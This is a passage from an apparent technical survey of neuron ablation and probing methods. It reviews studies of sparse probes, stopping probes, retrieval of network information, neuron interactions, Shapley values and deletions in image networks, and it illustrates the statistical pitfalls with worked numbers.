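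Two years later, Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron, trained a classifier on the remaining units, and found that accuracy hardly changed and sometimes improved. A classifier trained on 100 random units did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Both results are compatible with the neuron carrying a strong signal that many others also carry. The 2017 experiment established that the neuron was nearly sufficient for the task, but this didn't show that the model stored sentiment in one place.

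Gurnee and colleagues ran the one-neuron test systematically, using sparse probes that take at most $k$ neurons as input. With $k = 1$, they searched for the single most predictive neuron. They applied this method to more than 100 features of text, such as its language or a word's part of speech, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to broad features such as "this is Python code". In early layers, features more often depended on combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated things.

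They always trained a new logistic regression on the selected neurons, so an intercept left over from a larger probe could not distort the result. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of positive examples caught). They also used precision and recall to interpret individual neurons. High precision with low recall may mean the neuron represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns instead of French. Low precision with high recall may mean it represents something broader, or responds to several unrelated things.

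This interpretation depends on the threshold, which researchers can move to favour precision or recall, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. In the running example, neuron 1 has a precision and recall of 88.5% at the Youden threshold. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of the negatives, precision rises to 98% and recall falls to 53%, so the same neuron would seem to detect something narrower than the label. A precision-recall curve across all thresholds would help avoid that mistake.

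### The stopping probe in the State Stream Transformer

Removing the top neuron from a more recent probe made it fail in one direction, and removing the other important neurons made it fail in the opposite direction. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, Thea Aviss modified Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google, so that it can run each token through its layers several times before producing an output. On 198 graduate-level science questions, going from one pass to four on every question corrected 12 wrong answers but made 36 right answers wrong.

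Aviss therefore trained a probe to decide when to stop. After each pass, the probe reads 5,376 activations from layer 15 at the first generated token. She labelled a state MUST HALT if the model had reached the right answer by that depth but would get it wrong with one more pass, and SAFE otherwise. The data contained 68 MUST HALT and 289 SAFE states. The probe stops the model when it gives MUST HALT a probability above 0.3.

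The probe is a small neural network with a hidden layer of 64 units. The "neurons" Aviss ablates are these hidden units, not the language model's activations. The probe's output layer takes a weighted sum of their values and adds an intercept, just as a linear probe does with its inputs.

| Hidden neurons left in place | MUST HALT detected | SAFE detected | Average of the two rates | Questions correct |
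|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 68 of 68 | 257 of 289 | 94.5% | 117 |
| Top 10 | 68 of 68 | 250 of 289 | 93.3% | 117 |
| Top 10 without neuron 44 | 68 of 68 | 10 of 289 | 51.7% | 102 |
| Neuron 44 and the 54 minor ones | 0 of 68 | 289 of 289 | 50.0% | 90 |

Without neuron 44, the probe stops the model almost every time, so the number of correct answers is close to the 101 from a single pass. With neuron 44 but without the other nine, the probe never stops the model, and the extra passes turn 31 right answers wrong. This second condition only approximates keeping one neuron because Aviss left 54 minor neurons in place, though zeroing those 54 in the full probe had not changed the number of correct answers.

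Overall accuracy on the 357 states would hide the second failure, because 81% of the states are SAFE and the probe that never stops gets all of these right.

Aviss concludes that the decision comes from a balance between nine neurons that detect the need to halt and an offset from neuron 44, and that neither part works alone. The balance is real, but an offset need not contain any information about the state. Suppose nine neurons together add 8 to the score of every MUST HALT state and 2 to the score of every SAFE state, a tenth adds −5 to both, and the probe halts when the score is above 0. The scores are 3 and −3, so the probe is always right. Without the tenth neuron, they are 8 and 2, and the probe always halts. With only the tenth neuron, both scores are −5, and the probe never halts. This is the pattern Aviss found, even though the tenth neuron here is a constant that an adjustment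 to the intercept could replace.

Some evidence suggests that neuron 44 acts mainly as an offset. Aviss approximated the probe by a single direction in the language model's activations and found that removing neuron 44 hardly changed that direction (correlation 0.995). If the direction is nearly the same, the probe probably ranks the states in nearly the same order, and a new threshold might restore most of the lost SAFE detections. This remains a guess because she gives no AUROC for the probe without neuron 44 or for neuron 44 alone. Replacing neuron 44 by its mean would settle much of the question. If the number of correct answers returned to about 117, the probe would need only the neuron's average value.

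Neuron 44's top rank doesn't show that it is informative either. Aviss ranked the neurons by the average absolute size of their contributions to the score, and neuron 44 accounted for 20.4% of the total. An equally large contribution that was the same for every input would rank just as high.

The probe failed in a similar way when she ablated its inputs. Keeping the 1,000 most heavily weighted activations and zeroing the rest gave 117 correct answers, but keeping 1,500 gave 99. The additional 500 shifted the scores, and the activations that normally offset that shift were still zeroed.

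All these counts come from states that Aviss also used to train the probe. That is acceptable for finding out what this probe depends on, but it exaggerates how well the probe works. When she retrained the probe with one MUST HALT question left out at a time, it classified 29 of the 48 left-out questions correctly.

### One neuron against whole attention heads

If a newly trained probe performs poorly, a leftover intercept can't be the reason. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, trained such probes on five language models to detect when a model is looking up an internet address. In the prompts of interest, the model had to copy either a website's name or its IP address from a record containing both. The contrasting prompts were questions about something else, such as the website's category, the meaning of "IP", or a sum.

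They selected between one and nine attention heads per model and trained a logistic regression on the heads' full output. They then trained a one-variable probe on a single neuron, meaning one dimension of a head's output. They chose the neuron whose removal from the running model most lowered the probability of the right answer. For comparison, they trained probes on random neurons from the same head and averaged the AUROC over 20 draws.

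| Model | Whole heads: accuracy | One neuron: accuracy | One neuron: AUROC | Random neuron, same head: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 1.000 | 0.680 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.748 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 99.9% | 86.6% | 0.969 | 0.675 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% | 53.9% | 0.665 | 0.633 |

In three models, one neuron does about as well as the whole heads. The other two fall short for different reasons. If the scores in two equally large classes follow normal curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.969 corresponds to roughly 91% accuracy at the best threshold. Gemma-4-E2B's neuron reached 86.6%, so a better threshold might add a few points, but most of the gap to 99.9% comes from overlap between the classes. Qwen3-8B's neuron ranks the examples badly, with an AUROC of 0.665, so even the best threshold would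 give only about 62%.

Its 53.9% accuracy may be worse than always answering "no". The positive prompts came from two of the study's five conditions, so if the conditions were equally large, that strategy would be right 60% of the time.

The random neurons score well above 0.5 on average, as expected, since training a new probe sets the sign of its weight and the two kinds of prompt differ in many ways. Their scores vary a lot within a head, with standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.18. In Gemma-4-E4B the selected neuron's perfect score is only 1.4 standard deviations above the random average, so some random neurons in that head probably come close to it.

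The Qwen3-8B result doesn't establish Kadir and colleagues' conclusion that the head's signal can't be reduced to any one dimension and needs most of its 128 dimensions together. The AUROC of 0.665 belongs to the neuron that mattered most for the model's answer, which may not be the one that best separates the prompts. Ranking neurons by how informative their activations were about the label put a different dimension of the same head first. Given the spread among random neurons, some of the other 127 dimensions probably score higher than 0.665. Training a one-variable probe on each of the 128 dimensions would show whether any of them is good enough and would take very little compute.

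### When the ranking reverses on new data

Kadir and colleagues then applied the probes, without retraining, to 500 records from a different source and 500 trivia questions. The records came from CAIDA, an organisation that collects internet measurements, and mostly named equipment belonging to internet providers instead of consumer websites. The probes that read whole heads kept AUROCs of at least 0.971. The one-neuron probes did much worse:

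| Model | One neuron: AUROC on the original source | One neuron: AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 0.463 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.285 |

Three of the five AUROCs are below 0.5. With 500 examples per class, the AUROC of an uninformative neuron has a standard error of about 0.018. Gemma-4-E2B's 0.463 is only about two standard errors below 0.5, so the neuron may have stopped being informative. Qwen3.5-9B's 0.285 is about 12 standard errors below, so that neuron still separates the two kinds of prompt, but its activation is now usually higher on the wrong kind.

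*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a comparable reversal in a probe that reads a whole layer. The probe was meant to distinguish tests from real use, but on a new benchmark its AUROC for one model, Nemotron3-49B, was about 0.3. Random directions in the activations stayed near 0.5 on that benchmark, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A new threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, but changing the sign of the weight would, turning Qwen3.5-9B's 0.285 into 0.715. A researcher needs labelled examples from the new source to know that the sign should change, and must use separate examples to choose the sign and to report the result.

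The whole-head probes had a milder problem that changing the threshold could fix. On the new data, Gemma-4-E4B's probe had an AUROC of 0.995 but an accuracy of only 91.9%. It correctly flagged all 500 records but also wrongly flagged 16% of the trivia questions, probably because it responds partly to the wording of a question. It had also flagged every question that asked for an address without supplying a record. Because the AUROC is so high, raising the threshold should remove many of the false alarms while missing few records.

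## Removing neurons in groups to find joint use

In the running example, setting one weak neuron to its mean lowers the probe's accuracy by 0.25 points. Measured one at a time, the drops for all 15 weak neurons sum to about 3.8 points. But setting all 15 to their means at once lowers accuracy by 9.0 points, from 97.5% to 88.5%, so more than half of that loss appears only when neurons are removed in groups.

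### Why single drops don't add up

The weak neurons' contributions to the probe's score are additive. Each adds 0.32 to the mean signed margin, and removing all 15 lowers the margin by exactly 4.8. Their effects on accuracy are not additive. When most neurons are in place, few examples are close enough to the decision boundary for removing one weak neuron to change their classification. After several neurons have been removed, many more examples are that close.

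If the neurons in a set $S$ stay and all the others are at their means, the accuracy in this example is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} d_i^2}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is a neuron's signal strength. Neuron 1 adds 1.44 to the sum and each weak neuron adds 0.16, so neuron 1 is worth nine weak ones. The curve $\Phi$ is nearly flat close to 100% and steeper lower down. Removing a weak neuron therefore costs 0.25 points when all the others are present, 1.2 points when only neuron 1 remains, and 15.5 points when nothing else does.

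For a pair of neurons, we can measure the departure from simple addition by subtracting the joint drop from the sum of the single drops:

$$I(i,j) = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

*Hedonic Neurons* (2025), a study of cooperating groups of neurons in language models, compares joint and single ablations in this way. It calls positive values synergy and negative values redundancy.

Two identical neurons are the simplest case of redundancy. In the earlier probe that reads two copies of a label, removing either copy leaves accuracy unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 50 points, so the interaction is −50.

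As an example of synergy, let the label $y$ be −1 or +1, let $n$ be normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the two neurons be $x_1 = y + n$ and $x_2 = n$. The probe $s = x_1 - x_2$ is always right because the noise cancels. On its own, $x_2$ has an AUROC of 0.5, but setting it to its mean of 0 leaves a score of $y + n$ and lowers accuracy from 100% to $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor. Removing $x_1$ lowers accuracy by 50 points, and so does removing both neurons, so the interaction is 50 + 15.9 − 50 = +15.9 points.

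Removing the suppressor $x_2$ spreads the scores out without moving their averages, so the mean signed margin is 1 with or without it. A researcher who chose the margin for its sensitivity would conclude that $x_2$ does nothing, even though removing it changes the log-loss.

A negative interaction, or "redundancy," doesn't necessarily mean that neurons copy each other. Removing the 15 weak neurons together also lowers accuracy by more than the sum of their separate drops, but only because the full probe is near its ceiling. None of these neurons duplicates another. Their noise is independent, and no refitted probe could recover the 9 points. Correlations within each class help separate the two explanations. Near-copies share noise, so they usually correlate even among examples with the same label, while the weak neurons don't.

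Researchers also use "redundancy" for the opposite pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a model trained on single-cell biology data, cites earlier tests in which removing two related features together had less effect than the sum of the single removals, with a median ratio of 0.74. The paper calls this redundancy, but the formula above counts it as synergy. Publishing the single and joint drops is safer than publishing a label.

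### Removing from the top and keeping the top

With a ranking in hand, the cheapest group tests follow it. Cumulative removal takes out the top neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. A keep-top-$k$ curve does the reverse and leaves only the top $k$ in place. Here are both curves for the running example, with a frozen probe and mean ablation:

| $k$ | Accuracy with the top $k$ removed | Accuracy with only the top $k$ kept |
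|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 89.7% |
| 5 | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 83.6% | 95.5% |
| 15 | 65.5% | 97.2% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 97.5% |

The probe reaches 92.5% accuracy with only the top five neurons and 90.8% with only the other eleven. Someone might conclude from the keep-top-$k$ curve alone that the probe relies on just those five neurons, or from the removal curve alone that it hardly needs them.

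A step in either curve is also weak evidence about the neuron added or removed at that step. If two copies rank first and second, the removal curve is flat at $k=1$ and falls by 50 points at $k=2$. Swapping their ranks would leave the curve unchanged, but the drop would then coincide with the removal of the other copy.

Early studies of language models relied on curves like these. In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues kept the top or bottom 10, 15 or 20% of neurons, ranked by probe weight, and set the rest to 0. They also trained new probes on the same subsets. The results below are for probes that predict English parts of speech from the neurons of a translation model.

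| Neurons kept | Frozen probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The top neurons outperform the bottom ones by 63 points with a frozen probe, but by only 4 with new probes. Ranking neurons by weight almost guarantees a large gap with a frozen probe, as it did for the ambiguity neurons, yet Dalvi and colleagues took the 63-point gap as evidence that their ranking was correct.

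The new probes show that the bottom neurons carry information. But 87.2% accuracy is lower than the 91.6% from giving every word its most common part of speech, so the bottom neurons may just help to identify the word. After retraining, the top 10% of neurons beat the bottom 10% by an average of 12.8 points in translation models and 25.5 points in language models.

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* compared the top and bottom 20% of neurons with a random 20%. With a frozen probe on BERT, part-of-speech accuracy was 90.2% with the top neurons, 28.5% with random ones and 16.9% with the bottom ones. For a harder task, labelling each word's role in the sentence structure, the figures were 75.1%, 71.1% and 59.1%. When random neurons do nearly as well as the top ones, the probe is probably using many neurons at once.

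The same work built "minimal" sets by adding neurons from the top of the ranking, 1% at a time, and retraining the probe until its accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's. The probe needed 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons for parts of speech and 1,500 for sentence structure. With a tolerance of about two points, it needed 250 and 698. These sets are minimal only among those taken from the top of that ranking. A smaller set may exist, and so may an equally good one with no neurons in common.

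### The AI-text detection neurons

Blicharz and Grunwald ran both kinds of test on the probes that distinguish human from machine-written text. For each of six text generators, they kept the neurons that an L1 probe selected in at least 12 of 15 runs. This left between 45 and 62 stable neurons out of 9,216. New probes trained on the stable neurons alone were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for the probes that read everything. (Every text helped to select the stable neurons, so the lower range may be slightly flattering.)

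They then took the frozen full probe and set the neurons that the L1 probe had selected in that run to their training means. Each run had 53 to 92 of these neurons, a slightly larger group than the stable ones.

| Text generator | Full probe | New probe on stable neurons | Drop without selected neurons | Drop without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 97.2% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA | 98.6% | 96.0% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
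| MPT | 97.2% | 94.4% | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 97.1% | 93.4% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 | 95.9% | 91.3% | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Cohere | 90.5% | 86.5% | 1.06 | 0.06 |

Each run had 1,500 test texts, so a drop of 0.11 points corresponds to fewer than two texts. Although the selected neurons carry most of the signal, removing them barely lowers the frozen probe's accuracy, because its old weights on the remaining 9,000 or so neurons work well enough without retraining.

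For Cohere, the drop was 1.06 points, or about 16 texts. Blicharz and Grunwald suggest that the signal for this generator is partly concentrated in the selected neurons. Cohere's drop is also larger partly because its starting accuracy was lower, since the same loss of evidence lowers accuracy by more points at 90% than at 99%. If the scores follow normal curves, we can convert each drop to a change in $z$, where accuracy is $\Phi(z)$. The change is about 0.06 for Cohere, 0.03 for LLaMA and between 0.01 and 0.02 for the others. Cohere still shows the largest effect, but it is about twice LLaMA's in $z$, compared with ten times in accuracy points.

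Removing larger groups lowered accuracy more. Blicharz and Grunwald also selected neurons by single-neuron AUROC, which gave 784 neurons and a drop of 6.90 points for MPT, and 491 neurons and a drop of 1.02 points for GPT-4. Their appendix in one place describes this test as removing everything except the selected neurons. But its figures for the L1 sets match the drops in the table above, so they probably removed the selected neurons here too. In that case, the remaining neurons for MPT can make up for much of the loss, but not all of it.

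The patching experiments replaced neuron values with those from a random text of the other class in the same broad category, such as news or reviews. Patching values from machine-written texts into human texts changed the prediction to machine 10 to 16 times as often as patching random neurons did. Patching in the other direction changed the prediction to human for between 0.65% and 5.74% of machine-written texts, 7 to 12 times the random rate. The effect grew with the number of neurons patched. For Cohere, patching one neuron in human texts flipped 0.13% of predictions, patching ten flipped 0.99%, and patching fifty flipped 5.43%.

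For one news article, replacing 62 neurons raised the probe's probability of machine authorship from 0.7% to 65.4%. But the same round of patching flipped the prediction for only 47 of 750 human texts. Blicharz and Grunwald call the neurons sufficient to drive the probe's predictions, but this is true only for a small minority of texts, because the other neurons outweigh them on the rest.

They summarise the signal as "easy to inject, hard to erase." Part of that contrast comes from the two interventions. When the classes are balanced, replacing a neuron's value with one from the other class moves the score twice as far on average as replacing it with the mean, and it also adds the other text's noise. Even in the running example, where no neuron has a backup, replacing neuron 1's value with one from the other class lowers accuracy by 28.7 points, compared with 3.6 for mean ablation.

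### Searching for groups without a fixed ranking

Curves only test groups that the ranking happens to put together. Other procedures search more widely, but the researcher has to score the test set more times. The table gives the number of times for each procedure.

| Procedure | 16 neurons | 768 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative removal or keep-top-$k$ | 16 | 768 |
| Greedy removal, down to no neurons | 136 | 295,296 |
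| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | 16,000 | 768,000 |
| All subsets | 65,536 | about $10^{231}$ |

With a frozen linear probe, each scoring takes so little compute that even 768,000 are practical on a laptop. If every group needs a refitted probe, only the first row still takes little compute.

In greedy removal, the researcher tries removing each remaining neuron on its own, permanently removes the one whose loss lowers accuracy the most, and repeats. This finds backups that a fixed ranking misses, because a neuron's importance can rise when its partner is removed. If two neurons are copies and one has been removed, removing the other lowers accuracy by 50 points.

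Greedy removal is likely to miss three copies when any one of them is enough. Removing one or two copies doesn't lower accuracy, so accuracy can't guide the search towards them, and the search is unlikely to pick two of the three by chance among 768 neurons. Searching by log-loss instead of accuracy helps, since the probe usually becomes less confident each time a copy is removed. Searching by mean margin doesn't help in a linear probe, because each neuron's effect on the margin is the same whichever others have been removed, so the search only sorts the neurons once.

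As with any ranking, the final group's drop should come from examples that the search did not use.

### All 64 subsets of six neurons

When a group is small enough, a researcher can test every subset. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They first looked for "communities" of feed-forward neurons that tended to matter for the same predictions across ten million prompts. One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an".

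For the subset test, they set the other feed-forward neurons in those six layers to 0, except four that rank among the most important neurons on more than a fifth of prompts. They then kept each possible subset of the six in turn and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction. KL divergence is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the table, A, B and C are the community's neurons in layers 14, 5 and 12.

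| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| A and B | 0.07 |
| B and C | about 0.2 |
| A only | 0.68 |
| All except A and B | 0.65 |
| All except A, B and C | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing neurons one at a time would suggest that all six are dispensable, including A, which accounts for most of the probe's performance when it is the only one left. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern redundant voting. The neurons' votes have unequal weight, and several different combinations are enough to determine the decision.

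They ran the test on 100 prompts that they already knew depended on the whole community, so a large effect from removing all six neurons was expected. But the selection did not require each neuron to be replaceable. The group's effect also held on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" that they chose without this filter, where removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99.

On the same 8,000 prompts, removing nearly all the feed-forward neurons in the six layers, including the community, gave a median of only 3.15. Removing about 86,000 neurons did less damage than removing six of them, presumably because the remaining neurons push towards different words when the community is not there to counter them. So removing a larger group doesn't always cause a larger drop.

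Not all groups of neurons are redundant. In a community of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so single-neuron ablation would have been enough to identify that neuron.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons on questions that take two steps to answer. For example, the model must go from the Eiffel Tower to France, then from France to Paris. Yavuz copied in the neurons' activations from a question that asks only for the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as France, over the right one.

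The neurons acted almost independently. Summing the effects of removing each neuron on the margin between the two answers predicted the effect of removing a whole subset well, with a median $R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90. The true effects were about a fifth smaller than the sums. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above the threshold Yavuz had set.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. Small effects that add up could explain this without a special backup mechanism, because many different combinations of neurons could reach the fixed point at which the answer flips. Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Separate subsets could flip the answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing results from one model, so the pattern needs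 confirming on new questions.

### Shapley values

A neuron's effect depends on which others are present, so one way to give it a single number is to average over all the possibilities. Imagine adding the neurons to an empty probe one at a time, in random order. A neuron's Shapley value is the average gain in performance when it arrives, over all possible orders. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) writes it as a sum over subsets, which in the notation used here is

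$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)}{\binom{d-1}{|S|}}$$

where $d$ is the number of neurons and $u(S)$ is the probe's performance with only the neurons in $S$. The division gives every group size the same total weight. A neuron that never changes performance gets 0, and two neurons with the same effect in every subset get equal values. The values also sum to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$, the full probe's advantage over an empty one, as *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) points out. Neither single drops nor standalone performances have this property.

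The next table gives the values for the examples in this section, in points of accuracy, with a frozen probe and mean ablation.

| Example | Neuron | Drop when removed | Gain over chance when alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | either copy | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Suppressor pair | $x_1$ | 50 | 34.1 | 42.1 |
| Suppressor pair | $x_2$ | 15.9 | 0 | 7.9 |
| Running example | neuron 1 | 3.6 | 38.5 | 11.7 |
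| Running example | each weak neuron | 0.25 | 15.5 | 2.4 |

With two neurons, a neuron's Shapley value is the average of its drop and its gain. Adding the suppressor $x_2$ first gains nothing and adding it second gains 15.9 points, so its value is 7.9. With more neurons, the average also includes the gains from adding the neuron to groups of intermediate size. In the running example, the Shapley values sum to the full 47.5 points above chance, allowing for rounding (11.7 + 15 × 2.4).

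Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every subset of neurons, so researchers usually sample. *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (2019) proposes a sampling procedure. Its Shapley rankings identified dispensable neurons more reliably than rankings by weight, so the pruned networks performed better at the same size. *Neuron ranking* (2019) defines the Shapley value using the orders in which neurons can be added, which suggests the simplest sampling method: drawing an order at random, adding the neurons one by one, recording each gain, and averaging over many orders.

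Correlated neurons make the values hard to interpret. If a probe reads ten copies of a perfect signal and needs only one, each copy gets 5 points. Deleting nine copies before the analysis would give the tenth all 50 points, although the neuron itself would be the same. A low value can therefore mean a weak neuron or a strong one with many copies. A middling value, such as 7.9 points, is also ambiguous because the neuron could be a suppressor or could carry a little information of its own.

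The choice between a frozen and a refitted probe also matters more when neurons are correlated. If a label is stored twice and the probe reads only one copy, freezing the probe gives that copy 50 points and the other 0, while refitting it for every subset gives each copy 25. *HINT* (2022), which ranks neurons in image networks, argues against ranking them by weight because that treats them as independent. Its method retrains the classifier for each sampled subset while randomising the other neurons, so its values describe what the activations contain rather than what one particular probe uses.

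With a frozen probe, holding one of two near-copies at its mean while the other varies also creates combinations of activations that never occur in real data, and most of the subsets in the Shapley average contain such combinations. Shapley values divide up a total fairly, but a researcher who suspects that two neurons compensate for each other's removal learns more from removing both and measuring the joint drop in accuracy.

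### Combining the two single-neuron tests

Most researchers will start with the two single-neuron tests, and the results can help them choose which groups to remove. The table assumes mean ablation of a frozen probe, a preset threshold for what counts as a large drop, and AUROC as the measure of how strong a neuron is alone.

A neuron's place in the table depends on the rest of the probe. With a one-point threshold, the accuracy drop from removing neuron 1 counts as large in the running example but small in the version with 60 weak neurons, although the neuron's AUROC on its own is the same in both.

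| Drop when removed | Alone | Readings that remain possible | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Strong | The neuron carries information that the others lack. Or others carry it too, but this probe gives them too little weight. | Refit the probe without the neuron. If accuracy returns, other neurons carry the same information. |
| Small | Strong | Near-copies cover for the neuron, as the close partners of most hallucination neurons might. Or it adds separate evidence to a probe that is already near its ceiling. | Remove the neuron together with those that correlate with it within each class. Compare the drop with that for random groups of similar variance. |
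| Large | Weak | The neuron is a suppressor that cancels noise in others. Or its mean is a poor replacement and shifts the boundary, a problem related to the offset from neuron 44 in the stopping probe. | Reset the threshold on held-out data. If the drop remains, remove the neuron's closest correlates with and without it, and look for a positive interaction. |
| Small | Weak | The probe doesn't use the neuron. Or the neuron is one of many weak ones that matter together, or a suppressor with a copy. | Remove all the neurons in this row at once. If accuracy falls, split them in half and test each half. If neither half costs much, the halves may be covering for each other. |

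## Whether the result says anything about the network itself

Removing a neuron from a probe's input does not change what the network does. Training sets the probe's weights from the activations and the labels, without using the weights that the network's later layers give to the same neurons. A neuron can therefore affect the probe's accuracy but not the network's output, or the reverse.

The earlier example of a label stored twice shows both errors. If the probe reads only the first copy and the network's later layers read only the second, removing the first copy harms only the probe, and removing the second harms only the network.

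In real networks, too, a neuron's effect on the output may not match how informative it is. Kadir and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the neuron with the most effect on the answer was not the most informative one in its attention head. The neurons for capital cities that Yavuz studied had nearly the same value on every question, so a probe could hardly have used them to tell the questions apart, yet zeroing them cut the model's margin by 27%.

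Sometimes the network has no relevant behaviour to test. BERT learned to fill in missing words, and its output doesn't indicate whether a machine wrote the text. To test whether BERT uses the AI-text detection neurons, a researcher first has to name an output that should change when those neurons are ablated.

### Deleting selective units from image networks

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues asked whether the units that respond most selectively to one class are also the ones that an image network needs most. They scored each unit's selectivity as

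$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then set each unit to 0 in the running network and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

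In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting selective units tended to do less damage than deleting unselective ones. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective single units may be misleading.

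Their measure of damage averaged over all classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured damage class by class in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Deleting a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels. For more than half of the units in the same layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

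Each class had only 200 test images, so the worst of 365 classes will show a drop by chance. If a deletion flipped 5% of predictions at random, half in each direction, we would expect the largest drop to be nearly 5 points. The drops for bedrooms and youth hostels are much larger than that. Deleting units also reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more than deleting random directions in the activations did.

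Selectivity predicted this kind of damage, but researchers disagree about how well. Zhou and colleagues call the correlation particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, put its size at about 0.22 and call it relatively weak, because many highly selective units were unimportant for every class.

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) deleted units in groups to allow for redundancy. Selectivity again predicted damage poorly when they ranked all of a network's units together, but deleting the more selective units did more damage when they ranked units within each layer, at least in networks with ReLU units.

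They attribute the difference to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, while two in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and deleting them lowers it by 1 and 2 points. In each layer the more selective unit matters more, but across all four the more selective units seem to matter less. This can't fully explain the earlier results, because Morcos and colleagues also checked their two larger networks layer by layer and found no positive relationship. Deleting units in groups instead of one at a time may explain the rest.

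A trained network might also rely on selective units even though it could have learned the task without them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation can't show whether this is the case, because it tests only the finished network. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their networks did not need selective units, and learning them sometimes made performance worse.

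### Probes and deletions on the same units

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probes and deletions directly. For each image class, they sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by how much more each unit responded to that class than to others and how active it was overall. They trained a linear probe on each group to recognise the class, then zeroed the same group in the network and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet and for 8 classes in three other image networks.

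Probes did best on groups of units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other classes. For many of these groups, deletion had no effect on the network's answers. Deleting groups that were both selective and highly active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, deleting such a group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average.

Concluding that the network ignores the other informative units is risky, because Hayne and colleagues measured damage only on images of the class in question. A unit that responds mainly to other classes often has low activation on those images already, so setting it to 0 changes little. The network could still use that low activation as evidence for the class, as the probe does. Raising the unit's activation on those images to its typical value on other images would test this.

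The role of activity is also uncertain, because zeroing a highly active unit removes a large constant as well as the unit's variation across inputs. Mean ablation would show how much of the accuracy drop came from removing the constant.

### The refitting check

A small effect in the running network may also mean that the information survived the deletion. This is the central argument of Jiang's *Refit the Probe*. Researchers often train a probe, delete its direction from the network's activations, and measure the change in the network's performance. They take a large drop to mean that the network depends on the information the probe read, and no drop to mean that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information, which researchers can check by refitting the probe after the deletion. If the refitted probe does as well as the old one, the information is still there.

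Jiang ran this check on small models that had to keep track of something as they read a sequence:

- whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity)
- how three objects are arranged after a series of shuffles
- how deeply the brackets are nested at each point.

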